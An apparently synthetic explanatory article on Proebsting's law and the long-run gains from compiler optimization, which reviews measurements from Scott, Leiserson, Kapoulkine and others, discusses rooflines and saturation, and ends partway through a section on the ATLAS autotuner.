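# Proebsting's law and the returns to automated code optimization, from compilers to language models

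## How code is made faster, and how a gain can run out

Code optimization means changing a program so that it runs faster but still gives the same output. Programmers do some of it by hand, and compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions, do much of the rest. *On Proebsting's Law* (Scott, 2001) dates research on improving compiler optimization to about 1955. The law is compiler researcher Todd Proebsting's 1998 claim that better compilers double the speed of typical programs only once every 18 years. Newer tools include autotuners, which generate many versions of a routine, time each one on the machine and keep the fastest. Language models, which are neural networks trained on text and code, now write and tune such routines too. How long the gains from any of these tools last is disputed, and the dispute depends on a few ideas about processors, memory and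 arithmetic.

### What a compiler does

A compiler works in stages. In GCC, the GNU project's free compiler, a front end parses the source text and converts each function into a form that does not depend on the programming language. The function then goes through a series of passes that analyse or rewrite it. Some passes run only when the user has switched on optimization, according to FSFLA's *GCC gOlogy*.

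Many of the rewrites are tiny. *Future Directions for Optimizing Compilers* (Lopes and Regehr, 2018) gives an example from the Go compiler, which replaces x ^ (x ^ y) with y because the two exclusive-or operations cancel. Others are large, such as copying the body of a function into the place that calls it, or replacing several additions with one vector instruction that performs them all at once. The large ones are risky because they often make the program longer, which gives later passes more to process, and because one rewrite can enable or block another in ways that are hard to foresee. Lopes and Regehr conclude that an optimizing compiler has to solve a collection of intractable search problems in very little time. A tool that can search for hours therefore starts with an advantage.

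GCC has roughly a hundred options that control these passes, and it groups them into optimization levels because few users want to choose among them one by one. According to GCC's *Options That Control Optimization*, the default level, -O0, disables most passes so that compilation is quick and a debugger shows what a programmer would expect from the source code. Level -O1 adds the passes that take little compilation time. Level -O2 adds nearly all those that don't make the program larger in order to make it faster, and -O3 adds more aggressive changes to loops, including exchanging their order and splitting them. Jambor, Hubička and colleagues, in *Advanced Optimization and New Capabilities of GCC 15*, recommend -O2 for most software and -O3 for programs that compute heavily. Neither level loosens the rules of floating-point arithmetic, except by fusing a multiplication and an addition into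 one step. A separate option, -ffast-math, loosens them further, which may change the last digits of a result.

### Matrix multiplication and the cost of memory

Programs often spend much of their running time in a few small routines. Such a routine is a kernel (the word has nothing to do here with the kernel of an operating system). Matrix multiplication is the usual example, and it makes up most of the work in a neural network. To multiply two n × n matrices A and B, the program computes each entry of the result C from one row of A and one column of B:

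```
for i = 0 to n-1
  for j = 0 to n-1
    for k = 0 to n-1
      C[i][j] = C[i][j] + A[i][k] * B[k][j]
```

This takes n³ multiplications and about as many additions, or about 2n³ operations. In *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication*, the opening lecture of an MIT course on fast software, Leiserson (2018) used n = 4,096, which requires about 137 billion operations. The code ran on an 18-core Intel server with a peak rate of 836 billion operations per second. At that rate the job would take 0.16 seconds, but the three loops above, in C and without optimization, took 1,156 seconds.

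Part of the gap comes from using only one of 18 cores, but much of it comes from waiting for memory. On this server, fetching a number takes 2 nanoseconds from the smallest and nearest cache (a small, fast memory beside the processor) and 50 from main memory. Data travels in lines of 64 bytes, each holding eight numbers of the size Leiserson used. The matrices are stored row by row. The innermost loop moves along a row of A, using all eight numbers in each line, but down a column of B, where consecutive entries are 4,096 numbers apart. It therefore uses only one of the eight numbers in each line of B before it needs another line. Putting the j loop innermost makes all the accesses run along rows. The result is the same, but the time fell to 178 seconds. The slowest of the six possible loop orders took 3,057 seconds.

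Even with a good loop order, the program repeatedly reads the same data from memory. Matrix B takes up 134 megabytes and the largest cache on each chip holds 25 megabytes, so by the time the program finishes one row of C, the beginning of B has left the cache and the program must fetch it again for the next row. Tiling reduces these repeated reads by dividing the matrices into square blocks that fit in cache and doing as much work as possible on the loaded blocks before fetching others.

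Tiling reduces the number of reads needed to compute the same number of entries. One row of C has 4,096 entries, and computing it requires one row of A (4,096 numbers) and all of B (16,777,216 numbers), for a total of 16,781,312 reads. A 64-by-64 block of C also has 4,096 entries, but it requires only 64 rows of A and 64 columns of B (262,144 numbers from each matrix), for a total of 524,288 reads. That is one thirty-second as many, provided that each number stays in cache for as long as the block needs it. In Leiserson's measurements, tiling cut the accesses that missed every cache from 8.6 billion to 416 million. The running time fell much less, from 3.04 to 1.79 seconds, because by then memory was only one of the things limiting the program's speed.

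| Version of the program | Time (s) | Gain over the row above | Share of peak rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three loops in C | 1,155.77 | | 0.014% |
| Better loop order | 177.68 | 6.5× | 0.09% |
| Compiler at -O2 | 54.63 | 3.3× | 0.3% |
| All 18 cores | 3.04 | 18× | 5.4% |
| Tiling | 1.79 | 1.7× | 9.2% |
| Recursive tiling, for all cache levels | 1.30 | 1.4× | 12.6% |
| Compiler's vector instructions, with -ffast-math | 0.70 | 1.9× | 23.5% |
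| Vector instructions by hand, and other tricks | 0.39 | 1.8× | 41.7% |

Intel's Math Kernel Library, a vendor library (a set of kernels tuned by a chip maker's experts), took 0.41 seconds for the same job, about as fast as the hand-written program. The compiler's optimization levels account for one row of the table, and -O3 was no better than -O2 (55.6 seconds against 54.6). Matrix multiplication is an unusually favourable case, and Leiserson warned students not to expect gains of this size elsewhere.

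### The hardware limit

No version of a kernel can run faster than the chip can do the arithmetic, or faster than the memory can deliver the data. If a kernel performs W operations on a chip with peak rate P, and moves Q bytes over a connection with bandwidth B, the hardware limit is

shortest possible time = max(W/P, Q/B).

The formula takes the larger of the two times and not their sum, because a chip can compute and fetch data at once.

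An NVIDIA H100, a graphics processor for AI work, needs at least 139 microseconds for the same multiplication of 4,096 × 4,096 matrices with two-byte numbers. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's online textbook How To Scale Your Model, gives the chip's peak speed as 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and its memory bandwidth as 3.35 × 10¹² bytes per second. At the peak speed, the 1.37 × 10¹¹ operations take 139 microseconds. Reading A and B and writing C moves about 101 million bytes, which takes only 30 microseconds, so the arithmetic sets the limit. A kernel that needs 200 microseconds can therefore become at most 1.44 times faster.

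If A has only 16 rows instead of 4,096, the arithmetic takes only about half a microsecond, but the program must still read all of B, which takes 10 microseconds, so memory speed sets the limit. On this chip, that happens below roughly 300 rows when the other dimensions are large.

These limits are estimates. H100s usually reach only 80 to 85% of their nominal peak, according to *How To Scale Your Model*, so about 165 to 175 microseconds is a more realistic target for the large case. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) points out that a calculation that ignores how data fits into the caches can give a time that no real kernel could reach. A kernel that may use 16-bit numbers, which the chip processes faster, can beat a limit calculated for 32-bit arithmetic.

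Most reports of success give a speedup over a baseline, meaning some existing piece of code, which doesn't show how close the new code is to the hardware limit. *KernelShift* (2026), a benchmark of kernel tuning on successive generations of hardware, compared expert-written kernels with that limit. Kernels from ncnn and llama.cpp, two open-source packages for running neural networks, reached only 7 to 8% of the speed the limit allows, while those from another library, KleidiAI, reached 43%. Doubling the speed of all these kernels would bring KleidiAI's to 86% of the limit but the others to only 14 to 16%. NVIDIA's internal kernel teams therefore measure their work as a percentage of the limit, as *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) reports.

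### Two kinds of saturation

Leiserson found the best tile size by trying several. The program took 6.74 seconds with 4 × 4 tiles, 2.76 with 8 × 8, 2.49 with 16 × 16 and 1.74 with 32 × 32, and larger tiles were slower again. Three 32 × 32 tiles occupy 24 kilobytes and the nearest cache holds 32 kilobytes, which is probably why that size was fastest. Most of the gain came from the first step, from 4 × 4 to 8 × 8. Searching further for one workload on one chip brings smaller and smaller gains, which is called saturation on one machine.

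A search can stop finding faster code before the chip reaches its limit. The search over tile sizes stopped at 1.74 seconds, more than ten times the 0.16 seconds that the arithmetic requires, and the versions in later rows of the table closed a good part of that gap through changes other than tile size. The search had exhausted its search space, the set of versions it could compare. Adding choices enlarges that space but makes it harder to search. For example, using separate tiles for two levels of cache means setting two sizes together, and a simple method such as binary search no longer works.

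Saturation across machines means that the gain does not return when chips and workloads change. A chip with different caches may well need a different tile, in which case repeating the search brings a new gain. Compilers can also gain from adapting to new chips. Jambor and colleagues describe a video-encoding benchmark on a recent AMD processor. The 2023 version of GCC correctly chose the chip's widest vector instructions, but this slowed the program because its main loops were too short to fill them. The 2025 version avoids the slowdown by handling the leftover work with narrower vectors.

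The gains from a search can therefore level off within an hour on each chip, while repeating the search on new chips keeps producing gains for decades. Some of these gains only recover lost efficiency. If a kernel drops from 60% of its limit on old hardware to 30% on new hardware, and tuning brings it back to 60%, the tuning has doubled its speed on the new hardware without getting it any closer to the limit than it was on the old.

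### One-off gains and growth rates

Going from -O0 to -O2 made Leiserson's program 3.3 times faster, and nobody can do it twice. A growth rate describes gains that keep arriving. If speed has risen by a total factor S over N years, then

yearly rate = S^(1/N) − 1, and doubling time = N × ln 2 / ln S.

Proebsting's doubling time of 18 years comes from a fourfold gain over 36 years. A recent comparison gives a similar pace. Jambor and colleagues found that code compiled with GCC 15 scored 5.9% higher on a standard set of integer programs than code compiled with GCC 13, released two years earlier, when both compilers optimized across whole programs. That is 2.9% a year, which would double performance in 24 years, but one pair of versions on one processor is weak evidence of a trend.

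The doubling-time formula gives a result even when growth wasn't steady, so it is easy to misuse. Suppose a new tool triples the speed of a kernel in its first year and adds nothing afterwards. The doubling time is under eight months when measured after one year but more than six years when measured after ten, and it lengthens with each further year.

A gain in a kernel also shrinks on its way to the whole program. If the kernel accounts for a share p of the running time and becomes s times faster, the program as a whole speeds up by

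1 / ((1 − p) + p/s),

a formula that bears the name of the computer architect Gene Amdahl. Take a kernel with 80% of the running time and make it four times faster. The program becomes 1 / (0.2 + 0.2) = 2.5 times faster. Make the kernel four times faster again, and the program's total speedup rises to 4. A third fourfold gain lifts it only to 4.7, and no further work on the kernel can take it past 5, since the other 20% of the time remains. Progress on the kernel was perfectly steady here, yet a user of the program would have seen it dry up. *There’s Plenty of Room at the Top*, an article on where speed will come from once transistors stop shrinking, likewise expects substantial gains from software and related sources but calls them "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic" and subject to diminishing returns.

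### Three views

One view is that compilers improve slowly, at about the pace of Proebsting's law or below it, and that researchers would do better to work on something else, perhaps programmer productivity, as *On Proebsting's Law* (2022) quotes Proebsting suggesting. A second view is that automatic tuning stops finding gains on any one machine but finds them again on each new one, because an autotuner can repeat with little effort a search that experts would otherwise have to redo by hand. The most recent view is that language models differ in kind from compilers and autotuners because they can write versions of the code that no designer put into a search space. On this view, systems such as CudaForge may keep finding gains where a fixed search has stopped. CudaForge, one of several such systems that *Omokage* (2026) lists, feeds measurements of a kernel's performance back to the models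 that write it.

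## The view that compilers improve slowly: Proebsting's law and its tests

Proebsting published the law on a web page in 1998, partly as a joke about Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every 18 to 24 months. The blog post *Yannis' Law and Proebsting's law* reprints all three paragraphs of the text. Most people who have since tested the law found that compilers improve about as slowly as Proebsting guessed, or more slowly.

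### Proebsting's argument

Anyone can run the experiment behind Proebsting's argument, which is to compile a set of benchmarks (programs used as a standard test of speed) twice with a good current compiler, once with optimization on and once with it off. Proebsting takes the ratio of the two running times as the total speedup that compiler optimization has contributed to those programs.

Proebsting then assumed that optimization makes typical applications run about 4 times faster and that people had been working on compiler optimization for about 36 years. A factor of 4 is two doublings, so each doubling took 18 years, which is equivalent to 4^(1/36) − 1, or 3.9%, a year. Proebsting rounded this to 4% and compared it with roughly 60% a year for hardware, a rate that doubles speed in about 18 months. Kevin Scott, who tested the law in *On Proebsting's Law* (2001), noted that Proebsting had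 picked 4 and 36 to echo the 18 months of Moore's law with 18 years.

Scott estimates that 25 years of compiler progress at the law's rate make programs about 2.5 times faster, while 25 years of hardware progress make them almost 80,000 times faster. Proebsting concluded that optimization work "makes only marginal contributions" and suggested that researchers study programmer productivity instead.

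The blog post pairs this with Yannis' law, a 2003 claim that programmer productivity doubles every 6 years. The evidence is a small exercise, the KWIC indexing system, which took a programmer a week or two in 1972 and was expected to take a good programmer an hour or two in 2003. That is about 40 times faster over 31 years. The comparison is loose, because much of the gain came from ready-made software and from machines fast enough to run inefficient code acceptably. Even a third of that gain would still exceed 4% a year.

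Proebsting's method gives the total gain up to 1998 but cannot show when that gain occurred, however accurately the ratio is measured. If compilers had reached the factor of 4 by 1980 and then stopped improving, the ratio would be the same, but the true rate in 1998 would be zero. If most of the gain had come in the 1990s, the true rate would be far above 4%. Distinguishing these cases requires comparing compilers from different dates.

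### Pugh, Bernstein and Robison

The computer scientist Bill Pugh, of the University of Maryland, asked in the title of one piece whether code optimization, or research on it, was still relevant. Lopes and Regehr list him among those who have argued that optimizers are not worth working on, though they suspect that the argument was not quite serious. In Scott's milder summary, Pugh says that nobody will refuse a 3.3-fold speedup from the compiler when it takes no extra work, and that research on optimization still matters where it helps programmers, for example by making convenient language features run efficiently.

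The cryptographer Daniel Bernstein (2015) went much further in *The death of optimizing compilers*. His argument starts with what users do when computers get faster, and his example is a program that displays a file. On an old processor, opening the file takes 400 milliseconds, displaying it takes 800 and cleaning up takes another 400. As processors speed up, the user opens bigger files, until displaying one again takes 800 milliseconds. Opening and cleaning up don't take longer for bigger files, so after an eightfold improvement in hardware they take only 50 milliseconds each. Displaying the file now takes almost nine tenths of the total time, up from half.

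Bernstein expects the same to happen inside each operation, with a few small pieces of code processing nearly all the data. Experts will tune those pieces by hand or with specialized tools, and the rest will matter too little to need optimizing, which leaves little for a general-purpose compiler to do.

Bernstein also doubts that compilers can optimize the hot pieces well. Modern processors get much of their speed from vector instructions, which handle 4 integers at once on ARM's NEON units, 8 on Intel's AVX2 and 16 on AVX-512. Using them fully often requires a different algorithm or data layout. Compiler writers do not regard such changes as their job, and no compiler will, for example, replace a bubble sort with a mergesort.

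Bernstein's more extreme example is a chip laid out as a square grid of n small cells, each wired only to its neighbours. It can sort n numbers in time roughly proportional to √n by sorting the four quarters of the grid and then alternating between columns and rows. A designer who knows the chip can invent that method, but a compiler cannot derive it from an ordinary sorting program. The lecture's abstract, quoted in mjtsai's *The Death of Optimizing Compilers* (2015), describes general-purpose compilers as "falling farther and farther behind" what processors can do.

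John Regehr replied in *Compiler Optimizations are Awesome* that people who can tune code by hand are scarce and expensive, and that hand-tuned code costs more to maintain. If a compiler makes everything 50% faster, far less code needs hand-tuning. Optimization also makes programs smaller, which matters in cheap devices with little storage, regardless of how often the code runs.

The readers' comments under Regehr's post contain some of the best evidence on both sides. Svilen Kanev, whose team measured Google's whole server fleet, reported that running time was spread thinly over many functions, contrary to Bernstein's prediction. Another reader objected that any mature program looks like this, because its owners have already found and fixed the hot spots. A third, Anton, took an example from a 1982 book on writing efficient programs. The book's changes to the source code made the program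 2.7 times faster than GCC's -O3 made the original, and rewriting parts in assembly language gave another factor of 2. So Bernstein seems to be wrong that only a few pieces of code matter, at least at Google, but right that compilers miss large gains that a person can find.

Arch Robison, who worked at Intel, which sold a compiler, offered an economic explanation for slow progress in a 2001 paper. One of Regehr's readers summarizes it as saying that optimization is only a small part of a commercial compiler, and that it isn't clear a vendor should rank it above the other parts. Lopes and Regehr agree that economics decides how much optimization work gets done. The people who could write new optimizations also have to fix bugs, support new languages and chips, and respond to emergencies such as the processor security flaws Spectre and Meltdown. Since 2001, large companies such as Google and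 Apple have paid for much of the work on free compilers, which Regehr concedes distorts Robison's picture somewhat. If Robison is right, though, slow progress partly reflects how many people work on optimization and doesn't show that the possible gains have run out.

### Scott's test of 2001

Scott ran Proebsting's experiment on a Digital workstation with a 600 MHz Alpha processor and 320 megabytes of memory. The programs came from SPEC95, a standard suite of the time. Eight of them, including a program that plays Go, a C compiler and a Perl interpreter, work mostly with integers. Nine others are scientific programs that work mostly with floating-point numbers.

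For the optimized scores, Scott used the best results that Compaq, which by then owned Digital, had reported for a nearly identical machine. Vendors have reason to choose compiler options carefully, since they want their computers to look good, so these scores should be close to the best available. For the unoptimized scores, Scott compiled the programs at -O0 and averaged three runs.

Optimization made the integer programs 3.3 times faster on average, from 2.4 times for a Lisp interpreter to 5.0 times for a processor simulator. The floating-point programs ran 8.1 times faster on average but varied much more. Two, mgrid and applu, ran about 17 times faster, and the other seven averaged 5.6. The rates and doubling times below assume that these gains accumulated steadily, first with 1955 as the start of optimization research and then with 1965, which Scott considered as an alternative.

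| Programs | Ratio | Rate and doubling time from 1955 | Rate and doubling time from 1965 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integer | 3.3 | 2.7% a year, 26 years | 3.5% a year, 20 years |
| Floating-point | 8.1 | 4.8% a year, 15 years | 6.2% a year, 12 years |
| Floating-point without mgrid and applu | 5.6 | 3.9% a year, 18 years | 5.0% a year, 14 years |

Scott's own yearly rates are slightly higher (2.8% and 3.6% for integer programs, 4.9% for floating-point). Scott gives a doubling time of 16 years for the floating-point programs, but a rate of 4.9% doubles speed in 14.5 years. These differences don't affect Scott's conclusion that the law is "probably true" and that improvement for ordinary programs is a little slower than the law states.

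The floating-point figure has a more serious problem. Scott compiled the unoptimized integer programs with Digital's own C compiler but used the GNU Fortran compiler for the floating-point programs. Compaq almost certainly obtained its optimized floating-point scores with its own compiler, so the ratio of 8.1 combines the effect of optimization with the difference between two compilers. If GNU's unoptimized code ran 1.5 times slower than unoptimized code from Compaq's compiler would have, optimization would account for a ratio of only 5.4, and the doubling time would rise from 15 years to more than 18. Scott didn't measure that difference, so nobody can tell how much of the apparent advantage of scientific programs is real.

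### What "unoptimized" means

Scott saw another difficulty, which affects both sets of programs. Even at -O0, Digital's C compiler replaces short runs of instructions with more efficient ones and compares the efficiency of different instructions before choosing among them. The unoptimized programs were therefore faster than a 1950s compiler would have made them, so the measured ratio is too small. Scott answered that both techniques are so old that they arguably belong to the starting point. Compiler writers had described the first by 1965 and methods related to the second in the late 1950s.

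Lopes and Regehr argue that measuring the gap between optimized and unoptimized code cannot test the law, because "unoptimized" has no objective meaning. At -O0, a compiler produces whatever code its developers find convenient. If they improve that code, the gap shrinks and the compiler appears to have got worse.

In *Multi-Language Benchmark Generation via L-Systems*, da Silva, Leite and Pereira (2025) compiled 28 programs from the SPEC CPU2017 suite with version 20.1 of LLVM, the main free alternative to GCC. (LLVM's compiler for C and C++ is called Clang.) The programs ran 2.44 times faster when compiled at -O3 than at -O0. Over the 70 years since 1955, that would mean a doubling every 54 years. The ratio is also smaller than either of Scott's averages. Taken literally, that would mean compilers got worse between 2001 and 2025, which is an odd result.

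The tests used different programs and compilers, and processors have changed as well. Liu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *The Unseen Delta*, describe a loop for which GCC produces six instructions and Clang five. Both versions run equally fast, because the processor reorders the instructions and starts a new pass through the loop every cycle. Scott's Alpha, by contrast, executed instructions in the order in which the compiler put them. A processor that reorders instructions hides some of the waste in unoptimized code, so the measured speedup from optimization shrinks even if the optimizer is as good as ever. Computational Complexity's *Moore's Law of Code Optimization* (2015) mentions a related defence of compiler research, that some optimizations eventually move into the hardware and the law doesn't count them towards the researchers' progress.

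Most of the 2.44-fold speedup also comes from the simplest passes. The programs ran 2.32 times faster at -O1 than at -O0, and the passes added at -O2 and -O3 together made them only another 5% faster.

Lopes and Regehr nevertheless think the law's figure of 4% a year probably overstates the real gain. They say the proper test is to keep the machine and the programs fixed and change only the compiler. This is easy over a few years but hard over decades, because every compiler tested has to support the same platform and programs.

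### Old and new compilers on one machine

Arseny Kapoulkine, who develops the graphics library meshoptimizer, made such a comparison for a blog post titled *On Proebsting's Law*, the same title as Scott's report. He compiled the library's 8,500 lines with LLVM 2.7, from 2010, and LLVM 11, from 2020, then timed both versions on the same computer with the same 3D model of a dragon. The releases are ten and a half years apart, so if the law holds, the version compiled with LLVM 11 should run 1.5 times as fast as the other.

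At -O2, ten of the twelve algorithms had become faster and two slightly slower, with changes in running time ranging from a 26% decrease to a 5% increase. Speed rose by 13% on average, which gives a doubling time of about 60 years. Kapoulkine summarizes the gain more roughly as 10 to 20%, which gives a doubling time between 40 and 76 years, and proposes a revised law in which speed doubles every 50 years and the interval keeps growing. LLVM 11 also took 2.2 times as long to compile the library and produced 24% more code.

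This test may understate the newer compiler's improvement because Kapoulkine had already spent a long time profiling and adjusting the library, which left less waste for any compiler to remove. Yet part of the result supports Bernstein's complaint. LLVM 11 can automatically convert ordinary loops into vector instructions, which LLVM 2.7 could not do, but it failed to convert any of the four simple loops Kapoulkine tried, all of which suit vector instructions well.

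An older series of measurements covers nine GCC releases from 2003 to 2010. Vladimir Makarov, a GCC developer, tested them on one computer using programs from the SPEC2000 suite, and The Shape of Code's *Changes in optimization performance of gcc over time* fitted a trend to his results. For the twelve integer programs, speed rose by 0.6% per release in 32-bit code and 1.4% in 64-bit code. The releases came a little less than a year apart on average, so these rates imply doubling times of very roughly 100 and 45 years.

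For a small group of floating-point programs in C, the 32-bit figure was 12% per release, but its margin of error is so wide that it deserves little weight. The Shape of Code also casts doubt on the benchmark itself, because GCC's developers had used SPEC programs as a test for years and had probably already made the improvements those programs could show.

da Silva and colleagues avoided that problem by testing GCC on a program that nobody could have tuned it for. Their tool, BenchGen, writes artificial programs by expanding a few rules again and again, much as a branching plant grows, until the program is as large as the user wants. They compiled one such program with six versions of GCC, from version 5 to version 14, which appeared nine years later. At -O3 the running time fell by 27%. The program thus ran 1.37 times as fast, which corresponds to 3.6% a year or a doubling in 20 years,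 very close to Proebsting's figure. Compilation took about 42% longer.

The same test also illustrates Lopes and Regehr's objection that the baseline in Proebsting's experiment changes between compiler versions. The code that GCC 14 produced at -O0 ran in 7% less time than GCC 5's. Kapoulkine saw reductions of 3 to 11% at -O0 on three algorithms.

The most recent comparison found the fastest improvement. ServeTheHome's *The Case For Compilers* compared LLVM 20 with a development version of LLVM 22, about a year newer, on the SPEC CPU 2026 suite. Scores rose by about 5% on average with one copy of each program running, and the gain reached 7.9% with all cores busy. At 5% a year, speed would double in 14 years. But most of the programs barely changed, and the averages depend on a few that changed a lot. The translation program marian ran 110% faster on an NVIDIA chip, and femflow gained 20%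 on an AMD processor. On an Intel processor, the floating-point programs gained only 1.6% on average, and at that rate speed would take 44 years to double.

The table puts these results beside the comparison of GCC 13 and GCC 15 by Jambor and colleagues.

| Compilers | Programs | Time between them | Gain in speed | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCC 3.2 to 4.5, 32-bit | 12 integer programs (SPEC2000) | 7 years, 9 releases | 0.6% per release | about 100 years |
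| LLVM 2.7 and 11 | 12 algorithms from one graphics library | 10.5 years | 13% | 60 years |
| GCC 5 and 14 | one artificial program | 9 years | 37% | 20 years |
| GCC 13 and 15 | integer programs (SPEC) | 2 years | 5.9% | 24 years |
| LLVM 20 and 22 | SPEC CPU 2026 | about 1 year | 5% | 14 years |

These doubling times differ by a factor of seven, so they can't confirm the figure of 18 years. But they support the looser claim that better compilers speed up existing programs by a few percent a year at most. Even the fastest rate in the table is a small fraction of the 60% a year that Proebsting credited to hardware in 1998.

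### Why one pair of releases is not a trend

In Makarov's tests of gzip, a file-compression program, the measured rate of improvement depends heavily on which compiler releases are compared. On the same machine, gzip scored 933, 932, 957, 922, 933, 939, 917, 969 and 955 under the nine versions of GCC, where higher is faster. Comparing only the seventh and eighth versions gives a gain of 5.7% in about a year, or a doubling time of under 13 years. Between the third and the seventh, gzip became 4% slower. From the first to the last, it gained 2.4% in seven years, a doubling time of about 200 years.

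Measurement error is also a problem when the gains are so small. In a discussion of *Performance Regression in LLVM*, a commenter pointed out that many of the differences between releases were within 0.5%, which measurement error could explain. The commenter recommended controlling for it with a feature of LLVM's linker, the tool that decides where each piece of a program sits in memory. If a compiler really improves by 1% a year, speed doubles in 70 years, but a one-year comparison that is off by up to half a percentage point could put the doubling time anywhere between 47 and 139 years. In a ten-year comparison, the same error would hardly matter.

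A single program can also strongly affect the average over a suite. In a suite of twelve, one program that becomes 2.1 times as fast raises the usual average (the geometric mean) by 6.4% even if the other eleven don't change. Such jumps often come from fixing a specific problem. ServeTheHome suspects that LLVM 22 fixed one that had slowed marian on the NVIDIA chip, because after the jump the chip's score was only a little above the AMD system's, 173 against 150. LLVM can fix such a problem only once, so it would be wrong to project the gain into later years.

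A good deal of compiler work goes into supporting new processors, and a test that runs every release on one old machine misses it. One of The Shape of Code's readers complained that Makarov had handicapped the newer releases by making them all produce code for a Pentium 4. A test on a recent machine favors the newer compiler, because an old one can't use the newest instructions. Either choice is reasonable, but the gain measured on a recent machine includes support for new hardware as well as better optimization.

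### Slow progress with gains still on the table

Differences between compilers suggest that they are not close to producing the best possible code, even though average progress is slow. Liu and colleagues compiled the same real programs with GCC 15.1 and Clang 20.1, both from 2025, and found substantial differences in running time, from 5% to 80.8%. When one compiler's code is 80% slower than the other's, the first compiler could clearly produce faster code, because the second already does. Liu and colleagues confirmed some of these cases by copying the better machine code into the slower program.

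Their review of earlier research suggests that such gains arrive slowly partly because much of the effort has gone into inefficiencies that a modern processor hides. Researchers often look for missed optimizations by generating random programs and comparing the code that different compilers produce. Liu and colleagues re-examined 34 missed optimizations from earlier papers, using a simulator and their own reading of the code, and judged that only 11 had a large effect on speed. These included 6 of the 7 from real programs but only 5 of the 27 from artificial ones.

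In a 2010 post on the future of compiler optimization, Regehr called progress "excruciatingly slow" despite hundreds of papers a year, and predicted few if any major improvements from the optimizations that had historically mattered most. One of these is register allocation, which decides which values to keep in the processor's own small storage. Regehr expected more from superoptimizers, which search exhaustively for the most efficient equivalent of a short piece of code.

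### Young compilers

The law describes compilers that have been under development for decades, and younger ones can improve much faster. One example is Racket, a programming language descended from Scheme. According to Flatt, Derici and colleagues (2019), who maintain it, Racket began with a slow interpreter, written in C, that carried out source code step by step without translating it into machine instructions. They later sped it up by adding a compiler and a just-in-time compiler, which produces machine code while the program runs. The gains continued for some time. In a 2012 discussion on Racket's mailing list, *translate from Racket to Common Lisp*, one contributor reported that the language had become mostly faster on a set of old benchmarks over the previous three years.

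da Silva and colleagues' comparison of languages gives an idea of how large such a gain can be. V is a young language with two ways to produce a program. Its own compiler generates machine code directly and does very little optimization. Alternatively, V can translate the program into C and leave the rest to Clang. One of BenchGen's larger programs took about 3,200 seconds with V's own compiler and about 270 seconds by way of C, a difference of nearly 12 times. If V's developers closed that gap in five years, speed would double every 17 months while they did so, about the pace of hardware in the 1990s.

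This would be a gain from catching up, though. The developers of a new compiler can adopt methods that others spent decades working out, and improvement slows once they have used the best of them. GCC and LLVM have no older compiler to copy from, apart from each other. Racket and V are therefore exceptions that are quite consistent with the view that compilers improve slowly. They also show why a tool's age matters when someone reports rapid improvement in its first few years.

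### What slow progress is worth

Even a few percent a year can be worth paying for. If processors are the bottleneck, a company that needs 100,000 servers could do the same work with about 97,100 after a 3% improvement in its compiler. One reply in Computational Complexity is that 3 or 4% a year saves a great deal of time and energy. Regehr makes a similar case, noting that perhaps a few thousand people in the world work on compiler optimization and nearly everyone who uses a computer benefits. Proebsting compared how fast compilers and hardware improve, but an investor would compare the value of each improvement with its cost, and by that standard the field may do well.

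The more important reply is that optimizers make high-level languages fast enough to use. These languages let programmers work with abstractions, such as lists that grow as needed or numbers of unlimited size, and leave the compiler to turn them into efficient machine code. Without an optimizer, each abstraction would slow the program down, and programmers would avoid it. Regehr argues that the best optimization research often makes practical a style of programming that people used to consider impossibly slow, and does less for old programs.

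BenchGen's comparison of languages provides some evidence for this. Julia is a high-level language that doesn't require programmers to declare the types of their data. On the larger test programs, Julia's code ran faster than C++ code that used the standard growable array, though not faster than C++ with plain arrays. Da Silva and colleagues credit Julia's just-in-time compiler, which can specialize code for the actual types at run time. Go was the slowest of the established languages they tested. Its compiler optimizes less aggressively, and its programs also have to reclaim unused memory as they run.

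None of the release comparisons could have detected a benefit of this kind. They all use fixed programs, mostly in C or C++ and usually written with the performance limits of their day in mind. If a better compiler makes an abstraction run fast, programmers start using it, and the gain shows up as shorter and clearer source code while the running time stays about the same. This is a gain in programmer productivity, which Proebsting recommended as a goal on the web page, so he would hardly have objected. The two sides disagree mostly about whether to count such work as research on optimization.

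Reducing the overhead of abstractions doesn't help a programmer whose matrix multiplication is already written in plain C. In Leiserson's measurements, Intel's hand-tuned library was about 1.7 times as fast as the best version that relied on the compiler to generate vector instructions. At 4% a year, compilers would need about 14 years to close that gap, if the library did not improve. Bernstein expected specialized tools to take over this kind of code. Some of these tools were already old by 2015; the autotuner ATLAS had been generating and timing its own versions of matrix multiplication since the late 1990s.

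## The view that automatic tuning pays again on each new machine: ATLAS

ATLAS (Automatically Tuned Linear Algebra Software) began at the University of Tennessee because its developers needed a fast matrix multiplication for Pentium computers running Linux. According to Whaley and Dongarra's *Automatically Tuned Linear Algebra Software* (1998), the developers soon saw that making the code adapt itself to other machines would take only a little more effort. ATLAS became the best-known example of the view that tuning reaches a limit on one machine but brings new gains on the next.

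### The argument from changing hardware

Scientific programs usually do their linear algebra through the BLAS (Basic Linear Algebra Subprograms), a standard set of routines for vectors and matrices. The standard fixes what each routine computes and how a program calls it, but not how it works inside. A program that calls the BLAS therefore runs on any machine, and runs fast wherever somebody has tuned the routines. Chip makers and specialist firms did most of this tuning by hand.

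Whaley, Petitet and Dongarra (2000), in *Automated Empirical Optimizations of Software and the ATLAS project*, argue that hand-tuning cannot keep up with new processors. It typically takes many months of work by people who know both linear algebra and the processor, and a change that speeds up one processor can slow down another. By the time tuned code for a chip exists, they write, the chip is "generally well on its way towards obsolescence". If, for example, tuning takes nine months and a new chip appears every 18 months, users spend half of each chip's life without tuned code. A program that does the tuning in a few hours would remove almost all of that wait. Changes to compilers and operating systems can also make old choices wrong, even on the same chip. Yelick, Vuduc and Demmel give the same reasons for automatic tuning and add that new kernels keep appearing.

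Better compilers would be another remedy, but Whaley and colleagues argue that users will not accept compilation times of several days and that a compiler can only use the information it can extract from the source code. A library writer, by contrast, knows that the task is matrix multiplication and can carry it out in any way that gives the right answer. Whaley and colleagues still expect compilers to use the method eventually, for example by generating and timing several versions of a heavily used loop.

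### What a self-tuning library needs

Whaley and colleagues list four requirements for automatic tuning. Somebody must first find the routines that take most of the running time and isolate them from the rest of the program. The library then needs a way to vary the code of those routines, timers that give reliable results even on a busy machine, and a search method that finds a good version without trying every one.

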